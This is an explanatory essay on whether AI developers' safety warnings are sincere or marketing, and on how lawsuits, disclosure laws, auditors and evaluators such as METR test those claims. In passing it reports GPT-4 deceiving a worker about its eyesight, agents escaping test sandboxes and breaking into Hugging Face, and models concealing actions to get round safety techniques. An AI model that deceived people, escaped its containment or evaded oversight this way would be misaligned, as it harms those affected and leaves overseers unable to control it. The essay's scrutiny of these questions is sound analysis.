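In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce spam and abuse in bulk. Headlines described the model as too dangerous to release, though OpenAI had called its decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

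OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. By then, two researchers from Brown University had published a model of similar size. OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone could download the full model after that, and no wave of machine-written deception followed, so OpenAI's earlier caution can't explain why the harm didn't appear. People later used much better models for spam and fake articles. OpenAI was right about the kind of misuse but overestimated how much a model as weak as GPT-2 would add to it.

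OpenAI had no product to sell when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, but it set up a profit-making arm in March and raised $1 billion from Microsoft in July, so it had a reason to impress investors. Marketing is therefore a possible explanation for its warning about the model. But the warning's tentative wording, the staged release and OpenAI's later admission that little had gone wrong fit an honest mistake at least as well.

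OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 is a clearer case of exaggeration. It described how the model pretended to have poor eyesight to get an online worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. Quanta Magazine (2026) points out that the system card did not mention that human testers had prompted the model and intervened. Readers could easily conclude that the model had devised and carried out the scheme alone. Whatever OpenAI's motive, the omission made the model look more dangerous than the experiment showed it to be.

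### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. It said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws before attackers exploited them. Later that month, Axios' *We've been warned* (2026) listed as one of "Six facts. No hyperbole." that one of the latest models was so powerful that its maker wouldn't release it. The article thus presented the maker's own explanation for withholding the model as fact.

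One widely repeated result is that Mythos Preview turned known Firefox bugs into a working attack in 72% of attempts, compared with about 1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Critics who read the details found that Anthropic had tested the models on a copy of part of the browser that lacked some of its important defences. Nearly all the successes also relied on the same two bugs, which Firefox's developers had since fixed. Without those two bugs, the success rate fell to 4.4%.

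The comparison between the two models is still informative, because Opus 4.6 could rarely exploit even those two bugs. But the 72% does not mean that Mythos Preview could break into an ordinary user's browser 72% of the time. Anthropic published the 4.4% figure itself, in a 244-page report, so the exaggeration came mostly from people who repeated the larger number without its conditions. Anthropic could have prevented some of this by giving the two figures equal prominence.

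Outside tests had mixed results. AISLE, a security company, found that much smaller, freely available models could recognise many of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. Those models had an easier task, because AISLE showed them the relevant code, while Mythos Preview had to search for it in large programs. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, so the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

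The attack on Hugging Face in July and OpenAI's concern in August about Astra's hacking abilities suggest that the ability Anthropic had warned about was real and that a rival could match it within months.

It is harder to judge how much harm a public release in April would have caused. If there are few serious attacks, that could be because the warning helped the selected organisations fix the worst flaws in time, or because few attackers would have used the model anyway. GPT-2 was easier to assess because OpenAI eventually released the same model without extra protection.

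### What did withholding the model cost?

Defenders of Anthropic reply that a company interested only in money would have sold the model. Anthropic's annualized revenue had just risen to $30 billion, from $9 billion at the end of December, so customers wanted its products. Giving up sales suggests that a company believes its own warnings. How much Anthropic gave up, though, depends on what else it could have done with its chips.

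Suppose each answer from a new model takes five times as much computing power as one from the old model, and customers will pay three times as much for it. A company with idle chips gives up revenue by withholding the new model. A company whose chips are all busy would have to stop serving some existing customers to sell it, and would earn 40% less from each chip it switched. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic admits it underestimated how much computing power it would need. Some critics suspected that the model Anthropic withheld was not ready to sell. Neither point shows that safety was an excuse, but an outsider would need to know Anthropic's spare capacity to work out how much revenue its caution cost.

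### What Anthropic tells different audiences

Another way to look for exaggeration is to compare what a company tells different people. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic released its prospectus, the document a company must publish before first selling shares to the public. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks in the 335-page document.

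Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It adds that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing what they are doing. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warns that it may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are, and that an AI catastrophe could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

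| Audience | What Anthropic or its staff told them |
|---|---|
| Investors, in the prospectus | Advanced AI could pose existential risks, and safety measures may not keep up |
| Business customers | Anthropic puts safety first, so its models are a less risky choice |
| Television viewers, in September | The chance that things go wrong is "not all that high" (Dario Amodei) |
| Social media users, in September | The chance of human extinction within a decade is above 10% (Evan Hubinger) |

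The account of the television remark comes from a critic, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Writing as So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he describes an interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he believed AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject, and the remark was as close as he came to an answer. Nolan reports that Amodei has elsewhere put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. If he meant even 10% on television, "not all that high" understated the danger, since few people would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

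Amodei played down the danger in a television interview a few weeks before Anthropic's prospectus, which would have been an ideal occasion to stress it if the company were using the threat of extinction to sell shares. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw Hubinger's much blunter post as a blunder or as deliberate fear marketing. But these are only a few statements, and Amodei has also made alarming ones. Ortutay notes that he warned in September that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the internet.

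There is stronger evidence that companies use safety to market themselves to customers. Ortutay writes that Anthropic courts businesses by stressing its commitment to safety, and that AI's combination of enormous risk and potential is in some ways its main selling point. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. The listed signatories range from Soares, who thinks the danger is extreme, to Steven Pinker, who has long been sceptical of AI doom. People can thus object to the branding without thinking that Anthropic invented the threat.

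Some readers think Anthropic's prospectus understates the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding like a normal business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus describes harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. The prospectus mentions people relying too much on AI once, in passing, and never mentions workers losing their skills.

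### Why lawyers list every risk

Under US law, investors can sue a company if its prospectus misstates or omits an important fact, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A company therefore has good reason to check each sentence. The State of AI, a news site, contrasts this with Anthropic's earlier public warnings, which carried little risk and helped the company stand out from its rivals.

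Liability also encourages companies to list risks they consider very unlikely. Suppose that mentioning a risk would put off a few investors and cost the company $1 million, while leaving it out would cost $20 billion in lawsuits if the event happened. The company should mention the risk whenever

chance of the event > $1 million ÷ $20 billion = 1 in 20,000

A reader who finds extinction in the prospectus therefore can't tell whether Anthropic's lawyers put the chance at 20% or at 0.01%. (In the case of extinction, of course, nobody would be left to sue, but smaller catastrophes could produce plenty of lawsuits.)

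The length of the risk section is also weak evidence. According to Mills, Anthropic's was 69,800 words long, while Meta's was 15,600 when it first sold shares. But the section from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, was 50,400 words, even though hardly anyone thinks quantum computers threaten human survival.

Specific admissions are more informative than general warnings, which a company can easily copy from another's prospectus. A company can mislead investors by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened, which may be one reason Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken into real systems during tests. But it added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their tasks or trying to evade oversight.

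Liability can also discourage companies from speaking frankly about risks outside the prospectus. Chakravorti quotes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". If a Claude model caused a disaster, the victims' lawyers could cite interviews in which Amodei had predicted one. A company that exaggerated danger for publicity would be giving such lawyers more evidence to use against it.

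### Warnings that cost the speaker something

Talk of danger can also put customers off. In *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) compares AI companies with airlines, which learned to keep safety out of their advertising. By the 1930s, airlines avoided pictures of mountains, night flights and maintenance work because these might remind people of crashes. Gioino cites polls in which nearly half of Americans under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, and more than three-quarters of Americans trusted it only rarely or sometimes.

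The polls don't show that companies' warnings caused this distrust, and Amodei blames it on the industry's failure to deliver enough benefits. Warnings could also damage the industry while helping one company. If a hospital becomes more nervous about all medical AI models but still needs one, it may choose the developer that worries most about their risks.

The political drawbacks are easier to see. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic told investors its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Nolan describes the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which began after Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to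 stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic lost business over that refusal, which is good evidence that it will give up revenue for some of its principles, though limiting how customers use a model is different from predicting extinction.

Not every warning about AI is an attempt to raise share prices, because some of the people who issue them have little to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, so he could not profit from them if his warning raised the company's value. Outsiders may still gain attention or donations, and they depend on the companies for much of their information.

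Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, as writing that more senior employees were generally more concerned. If he is right, this is evidence against the idea that executives warn the public about dangers they don't believe in. But senior employees also tend to own more shares, so the most worried people also have the most to gain. Their concern could also be sincere but mistaken, since Anthropic attracts people who already fear AI, and colleagues who share a fear may stop questioning it.

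A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. Smoke alarm sellers profit when people fear fires, and house fires are a real danger. But the profit motive makes a seller's word weaker evidence, so buyers need to look at the fire statistics.

### Telling a warning from an advertisement

An observation helps to distinguish sincere warnings from marketing only if it is likelier in one case than in the other. In terms of odds:

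new odds of sincerity = old odds × (chance of the observation if sincere ÷ chance if marketing)

Suppose 90% of sincere companies with a powerful model would warn about it in public, and so would 90% of companies that only wanted publicity. Hearing a warning should then not change anyone's mind about the motive. Now suppose 60% of sincere companies, but only 20% of publicity seekers, would prominently publish a result that made their model look less dangerous. Someone who began with even odds that a company was sincere should move to three to one, or 75%, after seeing it publish such a result. These percentages are invented, and a company can have both motives, but they show why such results are useful evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's 4.4% would have been stronger evidence in the headline than deep in a long report.

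A sincere company should also soften its warnings when new evidence suggests less danger. OpenAI did something like this when it released GPT-2 in full. If a company's estimates of danger only rose, and rose fastest before it raised money, marketing would be the better explanation. Nobody seems to have systematically compared the dates of warnings with those of funding rounds, although both are mostly public.

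Predictions with dates would also help if outsiders could check whether they came true. Amodei's forecast about a takeover of the internet covers the period to September 2027, but he predicted that AI might be capable of it, which could be true even if no swarm of agents ever appeared. He could make the forecast testable by naming a simulated network and the share of it that a swarm would have to capture by that date.

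The most direct evidence would be what executives tell each other in private. Tobacco companies reassured the public while their internal memos acknowledged the danger. An AI company that exaggerated danger for profit would do the opposite, making alarming public statements while its internal memos were relaxed. The employees who have left Anthropic and OpenAI to speak out in 2026 describe frightened colleagues, and none of the prominent ones has described colleagues laughing about the warnings.

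## Can regulators, courts and outside evaluators make safety claims credible?

Government lawyers can demand an AI company's internal messages, which customers can't read. Courts can punish a company for making false safety claims, and outside evaluators can confirm that a claim is true if they have enough access. Governments and evaluators became much more active in 2026, after models escaped their developers' test environments.

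### What makes a claim deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law in the United States. Under its 1983 policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. State laws use similar tests. A claim can be deceptive even if the company did not mean to deceive anyone. A true statement can also be deceptive if it leaves out something important. A company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

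This test usually doesn't apply to vague praise such as "we care deeply about safety", which lawyers call puffery because a reasonable buyer would not treat it as a fact. A 2024 Texas case, however, concerned an error rate, which is a factual claim.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals generative AI software that summarised patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals.

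The claim was plainly material, since a hospital choosing such software would care how often it makes up information. Whether the claim was misleading depends partly on what the company counted as "severe". Suppose 2% of summaries contain a false statement, and the company counts one in 2,000 of those as severe. The rate of severe errors would then be one in 100,000, as advertised, but a hospital could easily think this meant that false statements hardly ever occur.

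The evidence needed is also hard to gather. By the rule of three, Pieces would have had to check 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, checking them would take 25,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work for one person.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled without paying a fine, so no court decided whether the figure was false. For five years, the company must either explain what any such figure means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor to substantiate it. This remedy is mild, but it would give a hospital most of the information it needs to judge the next advertisement.

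### The states' cases against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Iowa, Arizona and Idaho, each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June, and Texas and California followed within five weeks.

The eight states allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They also allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to kill themselves. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want court-ordered changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Some of their demands would also restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned, which nobody yet knows how to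 do.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that its protections for younger users are "industry-leading", that "no system can be perfect", and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Fortune also reports that OpenAI was reviewing its misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July attack on Hugging Face.

The states' claims are unproven allegations. To win on deception, they must prove that a particular statement or omission misled consumers. Proving that ChatGPT harmed people would not be enough, because a product can be dangerous even if its maker never promised it was safe. OpenAI does test ChatGPT, so the dispute may come down to whether the company implied that its testing was adequate, and there is no agreed standard for adequate testing.

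California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while for weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. A court can compare those assurances with OpenAI's own records. OpenAI has acknowledged that one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet in late May.

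Materiality may be California's harder problem. Someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes has probably never read anything about research sandboxes, so a false statement about them would not have affected that person's choice. The state is also suing for public nuisance, which depends on danger to the public rather than what customers believed.

California also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public can't tell from that number how many of the incidents were serious. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, investigators may need a judge to enforce their subpoenas before they get the documents that matter.

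Most attorneys general are elected, and a politician can gain from exaggerating a company's misconduct, much as a company can gain from playing it down. Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, notes that Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton was in a close Senate race when he sued. But OpenAI can challenge the evidence in court, before a judge or jury with no commercial stake in the outcome.

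### The FTC's document demands

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News (*FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). The confirmation came a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

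On 14 October, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that the agency asked about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and requested marketing materials. Investigators can use the marketing and incident records to compare what a company told customers with what it knew. Curi's source said the agency also planned to make senior executives testify.

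Some claims are easy to check without such powers. In 2025, the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency alleged that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general text. Outsiders can run that kind of test with a set of essays, but they would need to see OpenAI's internal records to find out how closely it monitors its agents.

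An FTC investigation doesn't mean that a company has broken the law, and even if it has, the agency usually can't fine it for a first deceptive statement. Instead, the FTC typically obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek fines if the company breaks it. A developer might therefore pay little for its first false claim about a medical model.

### Frankness as evidence

Legal action can also lead companies to disclose less. Anthropic told investors that its warnings might be used against it in court, and this has already happened to OpenAI. Smalley reports that Texas opened its complaint with an old remark by Sam Altman that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". California cites OpenAI's years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks to argue that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable.

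Liability can discourage testing. Suppose a medical model has an undiscovered fault that carries a 10% chance of a lawsuit costing $50 million, for an expected cost of $5 million. If the developer tests the model, finds the fault and partly fixes it, the chance of a lawsuit falls to 5%. But a jury could then learn from the developer's records that it knew about the remaining danger, and might award $200 million. That would raise the expected cost to $10 million, even though patients would be safer.

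These figures are invented, and a court could also punish a developer for failing to test at all. If courts did this reliably, developers would have little reason to avoid testing. The law on deceptive claims does less to discourage this avoidance, because a company can avoid publishing a false error rate by publishing none. A competitor of Pieces that had advertised only "highly accurate" summaries would have been much harder to pursue.

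### What developers must disclose

Governments can require disclosure, which reduces the advantage companies gain by staying silent. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, took effect in January 2026. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to fulfil them, and a company that doesn't sign it must show that it complies by other means.

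| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties limited to companies earning over $500 million a year | The strictest duties generally start at 10^25 operations |
| Published | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments | A summary of the training data, and under the Code, summaries of safety documents where needed to reduce risk |
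| Submitted to officials | Summaries of risks from models used internally, normally every three months | Under the Code, the full safety framework and a safety report on each model |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside evaluation | The company must disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but need not use any | The Code generally requires it, with exceptions |
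| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law also prohibits a company from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state doesn't have to show that any customer relied on a statement, which avoids the problem of materiality. A company that rewrites its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the changes within 30 days.

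The law's coverage is narrow. A risk is catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a medical model's wrong dose for one child doesn't count. Loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fell into another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a greater catastrophic risk. In October, the Trump administration announced that all AI companies must report incidents immediately, according to Curi.

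For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's limit for a single violation.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to impose those fines on model developers, demand documents, evaluate models itself or through experts it appoints, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after the break-ins by the companies' agents.

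The companies may have a strong defence. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this covers the tests. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but OpenAI could argue that it was testing its agents in a sandbox and never meant them to reach the real world. If that argument succeeded, the law would have little power over the unreleased models that did most of the damage.

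### Four levels of audit

Even when the law compels a company to publish a safety report, the company still writes it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors check developers' safety claims using information the public can't see. Financial auditors already do something similar with companies' accounts. The researchers define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify:

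| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can judge | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information the company provides | Mainly one system | Yes, as the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information and fewer of the company's assurances | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still | The company's systems, decisions and risks in full | No |
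| AAL-4 | Enough access to detect serious deception | Whether the company has hidden anything that would change the conclusion | No |

As the level rises, auditors need deeper access to the model's internals and training, and to the developer's computing use, decision records and staff. Suppose the developer of the medical model claims that doctors judged 98% of its answers safe. At the lowest level, an auditor might recalculate that figure from files the developer supplied. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview the doctors and read the minutes of the meeting where the developer decided 98% was enough. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out that the developer had withheld a second, worse set of results.

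Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, because developers keep changing their models. An annual certificate for a model that changes every few weeks would be out of date for most of the year.

Several of the researchers work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and would gain business if audits became routine. Their proposal is still convincing about the main problem, which is that a company can have good reasons to keep information secret and outsiders can have equally good reasons to distrust its summary. It is less clear that enough qualified auditors exist, because anyone who can find the flaws in a leading company's tests can probably earn more by working for such a company.

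### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving an outside evaluator access. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR access like an employee's. METR had already reviewed risk reports from the company, including, in March, an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developer's work (METR, 2026). Such reviews start from the company's own argument, but a team with access like an employee's can look for what the company left out of it.

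Anthropic has given METR's six-member team equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove confidential information.

The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reported that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts removed information that could help other developers move faster.

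METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, and roughly where, without having to ask as Milgrom's furnace buyer did. But they still have to take METR's word for what the missing evidence showed.

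METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With a range that wide, the estimate depends heavily on how one interprets the evidence, and other researchers can't examine the redacted parts.

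Outside evaluation has already produced some public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed a threshold meant to give early warning of danger. METR's willingness to publish this suggests it wasn't just trying to please Anthropic.

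Bot Mutiny reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. That is roughly half a year's work for one person, on one kind of risk. It does not amount to approval of Anthropic's other practices, including how its models answer parents' questions about medicine.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning for its first Frontier Risk Report. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. Studying four companies together makes it easier to notice when one is unusually lax, although each can still withhold the evidence that would show this.

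### Government institutes

Government institutes don't depend on developers for money. The best-known is the UK AI Security Institute, whose replays of the Mythos 5 attack made the model look worse than Anthropic's first account of its own incidents had. But the institute isn't a regulator and can't stop a release. It relies largely on developers' cooperation, and for the replays it lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model. Independence doesn't guarantee careful testing either, as the institute's own test had led to real attacks.

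Governments also have their own interests. They buy AI models, want domestic companies to succeed and sometimes quarrel with a developer, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. The European Commission is in a stronger position than the UK institute because it can legally compel access. That could make its evaluations more complete if it can hire people who know what to ask for.

### Who pays the evaluator?

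An evaluator that needs a company's money may hesitate to criticize it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

Anthropic's other main evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet.

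Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, that would be about $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of the firm's revenue of about $70 billion. Accenture could easily afford to lose that. A more serious concern is that Accenture's business of helping other companies adopt AI would suffer if they decided that Claude was dangerous. METR has no such business, but it needs Anthropic's permission to do its work. No law obliges Anthropic to let either evaluator back in after a damaging report.

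A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes the trial, in which some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and their factories polluted less.

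The trial changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Rechecking would be harder in AI, because eleven weeks of interviews are harder to repeat than a sensor reading at a chimney. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund would still cost little for an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres.

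### Accounting and aviation

Financial auditing has the same weakness as Accenture's arrangement, because companies pay their own auditors. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, restricting the other services auditors could sell to a client, and requiring independent directors to choose the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, along with disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors.

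A public company must also be audited, so it can dismiss an unwelcome auditor but must hire another. An AI developer that ends an evaluation usually doesn't have to arrange another. Accountants also have detailed standards, whereas Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

An airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator has certified its design. Certification can fail if the regulator relies too heavily on the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and its officials did not fully understand a new flight-control system. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the plane worldwide. No AI evaluator has the power to take a model out of use worldwide.

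US aviation law also limits the harm that lawsuits do to candour. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but doesn't punish anyone, and people suing for damages can't use its conclusions about the cause as evidence, though they can still gather their own. A similar board for AI could have investigated the attack on Hugging Face without OpenAI having to fear that the board's conclusions would be used against it in court.

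Texas has asked a court to require OpenAI to get approval for new models from a court-appointed expert, Smalley reports. This would be closer to certification, because the expert could withhold approval, a power METR lacks. But the expert would also have to decide how much evidence is enough for a system whose failures nobody can fully predict.
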